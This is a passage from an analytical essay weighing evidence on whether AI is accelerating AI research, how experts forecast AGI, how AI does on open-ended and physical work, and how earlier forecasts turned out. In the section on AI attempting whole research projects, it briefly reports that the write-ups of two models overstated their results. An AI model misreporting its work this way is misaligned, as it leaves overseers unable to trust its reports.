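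Anthropic does not dispute the general picture. In its securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, judged from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

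The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist replied sceptically in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. The best models overall are not improving at about four times the original rate, as they should be if AI assistance were adding a second acceleration. The simpler explanation may be that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

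This is a good objection, and it fits METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies. Epoch AI had also found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models, when coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which consists of unusual machine learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. But the objection is about public scores, and METR saw internal records that might distinguish AI assistance from a better training method, though outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

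Others have questioned the shape of the trend. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's large Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Progress would still have accelerated, but by less, and part of the rise would come from a single larger model.

### Productivity inside the companies

Direct measurements of productivity are less dramatic. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that programmers who returned for a later round took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, it estimated a saving of only 4%. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI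 tended to drop out of the experiment.

People's own estimates are higher. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. Anthropic staff reported a gain of about 4 times with Mythos Preview, and the company said the model had increased the amount of code they merged eightfold. In a July 2026 note on these figures, METR warned that lines of code are hard to convert into research progress. METR researcher Thomas Kwa nonetheless calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code output implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

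In May, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. Todd also thought that Mythos might be a lucky outlier produced by an unusual amount of training compute. METR's later finding about compute weakens that explanation.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors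 was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. Google DeepMind may have changed a lot in a few weeks, since it released several models that autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking imprecisely. The October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements. It also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve faster, so the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of the feedback loop.

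### The fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), released on 22 November, reports the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures, excluding the figure for an internal OpenAI model. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further tenfold increase in compute should reduce the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute would have produced a slowdown.

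The data show that something changed at OpenAI, but not that AI caused it. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply a backlog of human ideas and use the computing power it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks it should be the default explanation. That seems right. Pachocki expects a burst of AI-assisted advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think that burst had already come in the fall of 2026.

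The measurements may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the whole fall.

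Loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but two broader capability indexes stayed on trend. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until somebody explains the mismatch, a sevenfold change in loss should not count as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI.

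### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published its response to METR's Anthropic findings on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather use AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The system need not be able to do other jobs.

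They first work out how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the doubling, which the group converts to a speed-up of 1.7 times. This is consistent with splitting the doubling into factors that multiply together, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range, 2.4 at the top, and 1.3 for the estimate that includes other companies' models. A speed-up of 1.7 puts the world five months ahead of the group's scenario *AI 2027*.

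The 1.7 figure applies to overall progress, which also depends on computing power. Lifland and colleagues therefore stress that it is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. They are right, but this should also make readers more cautious about the estimate, because it requires larger productivity gains than most direct measurements show.

The group then uses several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

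| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can sustain the acceleration | 2027 |
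| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts have swung widely. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group's dates changed little in its August 2026 update, less than three months before the November forecast. In that update Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a date that moves this far because of one report could easily move back.

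The last row of the table is the weakest. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The group got the February 2027 date by keeping only the rare runs in which this happened. When a measured result is this unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, but so may the measurement, especially one with a range as wide as METR's. A forecaster who had trusted the model in August should have moved only part of the way towards February 2027. The date also gets later if the runs must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. They warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made modelling errors.

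The other methods mostly extrapolate from the same few months of progress at the same company, so they provide less independent confirmation than they appear to. METR's notes include a very different result. In February 2026, Kwa used a model with only eight parameters and predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research around 2032.

### How quickly the speed-up grows

The forecasts for 2027 depend on the speed-up continuing to grow. The table shows how much progress would follow from a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, measured in years at the old pace. The cases in which the speed-up grows assume it was 1.2 in May 2026, as Lifland and colleagues do in one version of their model.

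| Speed-up after November 2026 | Progress by November 2027 | Progress by November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.7 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.2 years | 5.4 years |
| Rises by 42% every six months | 2.5 years | 7.4 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart during the first year, particularly with measurements as noisy as METR's. By the end of the second year, the fastest case has produced more than twice as much progress as the slowest. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. But two data points are weak evidence for a curve, and any error grows as the curve rises.

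Compounding also requires AI to get better at finding good ideas at least as fast as those ideas become harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This supports the short-timeline argument, though a bottleneck may be hard to see before research reaches it. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

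### Experiments and computing power

Erdil argues that most important new methods work only at large scale. He expects experiments to slow AI research because they take time and chips. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share *s* of the time needed for research goes on running experiments, which AI does not shorten, and that AI makes the rest *k* times as fast. Then

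overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If *s* is 45% and *k* is 4, the gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the overall speed-up is 1.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure. Even infinitely fast researchers could raise it only to 1 / 0.45, or 2.2. The 45% is invented, and companies may be able to raise that limit by buying more chips or running different experiments. Still, METR's result is compatible with a feedback loop that has already produced most of the speed-up it can.

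Better judgement could raise this ceiling, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. In the same example, if AI cut experiment time by a factor of 2.3, the overall speed-up would be 3.0 and the ceiling would be 5.1. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI has what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

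The 2.3 comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured part of this ability with eight new, open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent always carries out the work, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the human standard.

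The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental compute (interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster pace continued for even a year, a shortage of chips for experiments would matter much less.

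But the same study found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The models are getting better at matching human results efficiently much faster than they are getting better at surpassing them. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every model its research problem, so the test doesn't measure how well models choose what to work on, which may be the most valuable part of research taste.

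AI does worse on tests that include more of this choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and pick the better one in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the right broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model with original and better ideas would score badly, but models this far behind probably have worse judgement.

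Another open question is whether small experiments are enough to improve AI. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could find many improvements to data by testing one dataset after another. This counts against Erdil, at least for data. But Patel and Han also think that the main value of model research was to make much larger training runs possible, and tests on tiny models can't show whether a new method will work at that scale. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4.

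### AI attempting whole research projects

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents a task closer to a complete research project. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

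In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The human researchers then judged the agents' work on both questions and rejected it.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI can already replace a good researcher. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that AI makes human researchers faster, because an agent that handles the engineering saves a great deal of time even if a person has to choose the direction. The samples are also tiny, with one training method and two questions, and the models that failed outright are no longer the best. For the 2027 forecast to be right, AI must go from making a small fraction of a human advance to replacing the world's best research teams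 within about a year of these tests. AI has recently progressed that fast in mathematics, but a proof is much easier to check than a research result.

### Researchers inside and outside the labs

People who work at frontier AI companies take the feedback loop more seriously than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

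They largely agreed on the first steps. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, takes over parts of research and eventually runs the whole process. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would happen once AI could do research independently, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

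Company researchers can see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI does, which is a good reason to listen to them. They may also have joined these companies because they already expected rapid progress, and some will profit from it. Academics usually have far fewer chips, so they may be more aware of how much research depends on experiments. They may also simply have seen less of the best AI.

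Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruiting partly from papers and workshops about self-improving AI. The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but the share of participants who held a view should not be taken as the share in the whole field. The interviews also predate the events of 2026. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use. If companies do this, outsiders will have to rely even more on investigations like METR's.

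### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A second METR investigation at Anthropic in late 2027 would be the most direct test. If the speed-up due to AI were more than threefold, experiments could not be taking up a third or more of research time in the way the formula assumes, and Erdil's bottleneck would look weak. If it were still less than twofold, rapid compounding would look doubtful. METR would need permission to publish more of its evidence, because a second estimate with most of the evidence redacted would probably not change either side's view.

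Results from other companies would help test nostalgebraist's objection. If Anthropic merely caught up on reasoning training, its progress should settle at the new rate, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind should show no further acceleration. If AI is driving the change, all three should speed up again, including on Google DeepMind's own index. Similarly, if gw is right that OpenAI's loss is falling because of a backlog of old ideas and unused chips, the fall should slow during 2027 as the backlog runs out.

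Epoch AI could also repeat its experiment with a training method that people developed and published after the models' training ended. If a model matched or beat that method's gain, and reported its results honestly, that would be strong evidence that AI can supply new ideas as well as labour. Several successes would be needed, since one could be luck. However, such tests may become less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

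The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by the forecast date would be stronger evidence for the forecast than a missed date would be against it. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives 5%. Arrival would favour the group by 12 to 1, but a missed date would favour the sceptic by only 95 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1. Even that assumes that companies keep working at full speed. If they agree to slow down in 2027, as several of their leaders have proposed, a missed date will be weak evidence against the group's forecast.

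## The dispute over tests, jobs and the physical world

Someone could accept that AI will soon do most AI research and still doubt that it will soon do most other jobs. AI systems have passed one test after another, from university exams to research mathematics, but most people who do the corresponding work are still employed. People with long timelines think tests leave out much of what makes a job hard. People with short timelines think AI will soon acquire the missing skills, just as it acquired earlier ones.

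### Work that is hard to check

Skills are easiest to test when the questions are exact and the answers can be marked quickly and automatically. Much paid work is harder to judge. A manager who drops a product, for example, may not learn for years whether that was right. This also affects training, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which of a model's attempts succeeded, which is much harder for a business plan than for a formal proof.

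In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Unlike the usual sceptics, they call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote. In it, two research teams rejected AI agents' answers to the teams' own research questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals on the first of six days and never fundamentally changed course afterward. When their own AI reviewers found faults, the agents mostly added caveats. Both runs ended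 with more than half of the model-use budget unspent.

The agents did all the engineering without help, so these look like failures of judgement, as the long-timeline argument predicts. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. A reader of the article added that budgeting time and knowing when to change course depend partly on the software that runs the model. Better software might fix some of these failures even without a better model.

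The study also can't show that the gap is growing, because that would take several rounds of the same test. AI's open-ended work may be improving as fast as its test scores, from a much lower starting point.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not clearly support either side. A computer could check the finished proof, but nobody had a way to grade the choices made along the way. AI can evidently complete a long, uncertain search if the result can be checked at the end. This suggests software and engineering design will be automated well before work such as management or diplomacy, where people may never agree on whether the result was good.

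### Longer tasks and rarer mistakes

The strongest evidence for short timelines is that AI keeps completing longer tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. On 20 April 2026, the longest horizon for software tasks at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and developers have released stronger models since. Fewer than six doublings would take the horizon from 3 hours to a working month of 160 hours.

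An 80% success rate still means failing one task in five, which few employers would accept from an accountant. If a model with Mythos Preview's horizon were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, it would complete an eight-hour task 56% of the time and reach 99% success only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly, but a model that is close to sometimes doing a day's work can clearly still be far from doing it dependably.

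In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor cite unreliability as one reason to expect slow change. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did much worse in hospitals than its developer's tests had suggested. People make mistakes too, so it is fair to compare an AI system's error rate with a human worker's.

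One reply is that a company can get reliable results by running a model several times. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and its failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time. But someone still has to recognise the successful attempt. Repetition therefore helps most with work that is easy to check, where AI is already strongest, and does little for tasks such as writing a business plan.

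Todd argued more generally in March 2025 that four sources of improvement would keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer, and better software for running models as agents. All four have kept working so far. This is a good reason to expect time horizons to keep growing, but a weaker one to expect good judgement in work without clear results, since the horizons are measured on software tasks.

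### Slow organisations

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, rather than as proof that AI will have little effect on medicine. They contrast their view with the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

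Many forecasters also seem to expect slow effects. In forecasts published in March 2026, the median economist, AI company employee, AI policy researcher, highly accurate forecaster and member of the public all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Yet each group's median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts.

Slow adoption should hardly change forecasts of when AI will be able to do people's jobs, unless AI can learn some of those jobs only by doing them inside real companies.

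### The expert panel's date

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has forecast AI that can both pass tests and do office jobs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 chosen experts from industry, academia and other fields. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

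The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI in this survey means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
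- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The definition compares AI with human performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as professionals learn to work with AI. It is lenient about cost and about the last tenth of each job, but the word "every" makes it demanding, because a single occupation such as psychotherapy could delay the date by years. A footnote in the institute's article instead uses a comparison with top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The two-part definition is the one to quote, since the article reports the results under it.

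The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' dates assume this happens. Their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
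|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so saying "Experts expect AGI by 2050" places the forecast about seven years too early. The 2057 date is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

The quartiles are probably the median expert's answers, in which case they also understate how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts. Many panelists presumably expect AGI well before 2039, and many others well after 2065.

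The AGI dates look rather late beside the same experts' forecasts of AI's impact. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be at least as important a technology as agriculture, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of agreement by then that AGI has arrived. A few very bullish experts could explain some of the gap, because they raise an average more than a median. The experts may also expect AI to transform the world before it can do every office job, or before most of their colleagues accept that it can.

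The panel's expectations have risen slightly. Among experts who answered both the first wave in summer 2025 and the eighth, the expected importance of AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Among superforecasters it rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. These are the same people in both waves, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast.

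### Forecasting what a panel will say

Respondents to the AGI question forecast when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. This gives the institute an outcome to score forecasts against, since no neutral judge can announce that AGI has arrived. But a respondent who expects AGI in 2045, and expects the panelists to argue for five years about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. The panel could also agree too early, but late agreement seems more likely, because the definition covers every office occupation and most members would have to be convinced about all of them.

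A similar question in the first wave led to an error in the white paper. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of that year. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", but the white paper reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

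Two people could both enter 23% and mean very different things. One might be certain that progress will not be rapid, but expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid anyway. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to.

Readers noticed the problem in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected the white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrections could not fix the data, however, because nobody knows which question each respondent was answering. At least one admitted to misreading the question, and others probably did too.

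The eighth wave asked for a probability, which avoids this mistake. Strictly, the 80% is the probability of a majority opinion on the panel. A careful summary would keep that wording, though most respondents were probably thinking mainly about when AGI itself would arrive.

### Why AI safety leaders give an earlier date

A survey in February 2026 produced a much earlier date. It went to people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for leaders of work on risks to humanity's survival. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of their answers ranged from 2031 to 2036, and none was later than 2045.

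The safety leaders' date is 17 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050. But their date is unconditional, so it is fairer to compare it with 2057, a gap of about 24 years. The two surveys also defined AGI differently.

| | Expert panel | Safety leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every mainly non-physical occupation | More than 90% of all roles in the 2025 economy |
| Standard | Beat the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical tasks | Do the whole job better than human workers |
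| Cost | Up to five times human cost | Cheaper than people |
| Availability | On the market | Machines could be built |
| Who decides | Most of the panel | The respondent |

The safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs and requires machines to be cheaper than people, which should make their date later. But it also lets them ignore the hardest tenth of jobs and does not make them wait for a product or for a panel to agree, which should make their date earlier.

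The definitions probably explain less than half of the 24-year gap. The panel's requirements for every occupation and for majority agreement might add five or ten years, but the stricter cost condition should offset part of that, and so should physical work, since the panel's definition doesn't require a robot.

Selection probably explains most of the rest. People who think AGI is far off are less likely to build a career around its dangers or be invited to such a summit. A commenter on the results complained that the event drew heavily on one circle of like-minded people, and that attendees had read influential memos from that circle. The organisers replied that many had answered before reading them. Either way, 59 people from one event do not represent everyone who works on AI safety.

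*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults on the same questions, and the results show how much selection can matter. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with only 5% of American workers. The difference in expectations about work partly reflects the kinds of jobs people have, since programming is easier to automate than nursing, but the question about discoveries did not depend on the respondent's job.

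Experience with AI may explain part of this difference. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of American adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Both groups linked automation of their own work to higher unemployment in much the same way, so they seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about the consequences.

Selection explains why the groups differ but doesn't show which is right. The safety leaders may have chosen their field because they understood AI's progress early, or because they were too easily convinced. The 2033 date is best quoted as the view of people already worried about AI, and it shouldn't be averaged with the panel's.

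### How long physical work should add

The expert panel left physical work out of its definition, while both AI Impacts milestones include it. AI learned language from an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable record of the forces and movements involved in fitting a pipe. Robots also learn slowly in the real world because they can't practise faster than real time and their mistakes break things. Simulations help with both problems, though they never match a real building site exactly.

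Robots made progress in 2026. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November, and in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a humanoid in a working factory, but production lines are unusually orderly, and 96% is low for a long job. If each step succeeded 96% of the time, a robot would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 13% of the time, so it would need to notice and fix its own errors.

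General-purpose language models can now control a simulated humanoid robot. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This supports the short-timeline view that skills carry over from one area to another, because the model was not built specifically for robots. It also shows how far physical skill lags behind mathematical skill, since models of the same family solve research-level mathematics problems.

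Forecasters have mostly expected physical tasks to add a few years. Several safety leaders said that including physical jobs had made their dates later, and one put the difference at one to three years. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters' median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, about three years after their median for a long, adversarial Turing test. Their median for general AI, which Metaculus defines to include assembling a model car, was more than four years after the Turing test median.

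These estimates and the results of 2026 suggest that machines could do most physical jobs roughly two to five years after they can do non-physical work. A delay of two years makes sense if AI greatly speeds up the design and training of robots, and five if progress depends on collecting experience in many real homes and workplaces, which more thinking by AI researchers wouldn't speed up much.

Forecasts should allow a longer delay and a much wider range for a milestone that requires every physical task, because the last tasks will probably be very different from production-line work. Replacing most manual workers would take longer still, because companies would have to build and maintain millions of robots, whereas a new language model can run in existing data centres the day it is finished.

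## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Most forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be scored yet because their dates are still in the future. But the same kinds of people have also forecast nearer events, such as test scores and company revenues, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI in mathematics, programming and business, and sometimes overestimated it in robotics. The largest errors, of more than twenty years, were in mathematics.

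### Tasks from the 2023 survey of researchers

In its October 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about 39 tasks as well as the two broad milestones, and each task received around 250 estimates. As a group, the researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues used a loose definition of "feasible", which required only that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

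| Task | 50% chance by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | 2028 | Very probably reached in 2025 |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 | Very probably reached |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2033 at the latest | Almost certainly reached |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2033 at the latest | Not demonstrated |
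| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not demonstrated |
| Do a study and write it up well enough for a leading machine learning conference | 2042 | Doubtful |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Proofs yes, choice of theorems unclear |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 |

Nobody seems to have run the survey's exact tests on the two software tasks, but there is good indirect evidence that AI can do them. RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, includes fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2, and by the end of 2025 the best model's average score was above the human baseline. By May 2026, the best model on METR's measure had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about three hours. Building a simple website that uses an existing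 payment service takes roughly that long, though an expert would have to check that the site was secure.

The researchers forecast that AI would take 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, but it took less than three. OpenAI's model proved the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, and mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November. The second proof makes it hard to dismiss the first as a fluke, although the first fits the survey's wording better because the task was to solve a problem "without more input from humans".

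By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd. Many of these proofs would presumably interest a top journal, but people had posed the problems, and the survey's task on publishable theorems requires the machine to think of the theorems as well as prove them.

It is less clear whether AI can pass the survey's test of writing a machine learning paper. Human researchers rejected the AI agents' work in the 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues. But they were judging work on their own question, and conference reviewers might be easier to satisfy, so a lab could perhaps still pass.

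Because "feasible" is loosely defined, the errors in mathematics are slightly larger than they look. If a lab finished a task in September 2026, the task may have been feasible up to a year earlier. A task that nobody has finished could also be feasible already. Perhaps a lab could build a fast laundry robot within a year if it made this a priority, so the lack of such robots doesn't prove that the forecasts for physical tasks were too early.

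Counting the hits and misses in the table would be misleading, because only three years have passed since the 2023 forecasts. A forecast of 2040 was too late if the event has already happened, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2040 has passed. Nearly all the errors visible by 2026 will therefore be forecasts that were too late, even if the researchers' errors eventually balance out.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey is more useful for finding forecasts that were too early. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Asterisk's 2023 review of the survey, lists forecasts that AI would fold laundry by mid-2021 and beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds by 2020. AI had done neither when the article was published. The researchers surveyed also expected AI to succeed at the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051 and prove publishable theorems in 2066, and both dates now look decades too late.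 Asterisk judged the researchers' overall record "just right", but that was three years before the results in mathematics.

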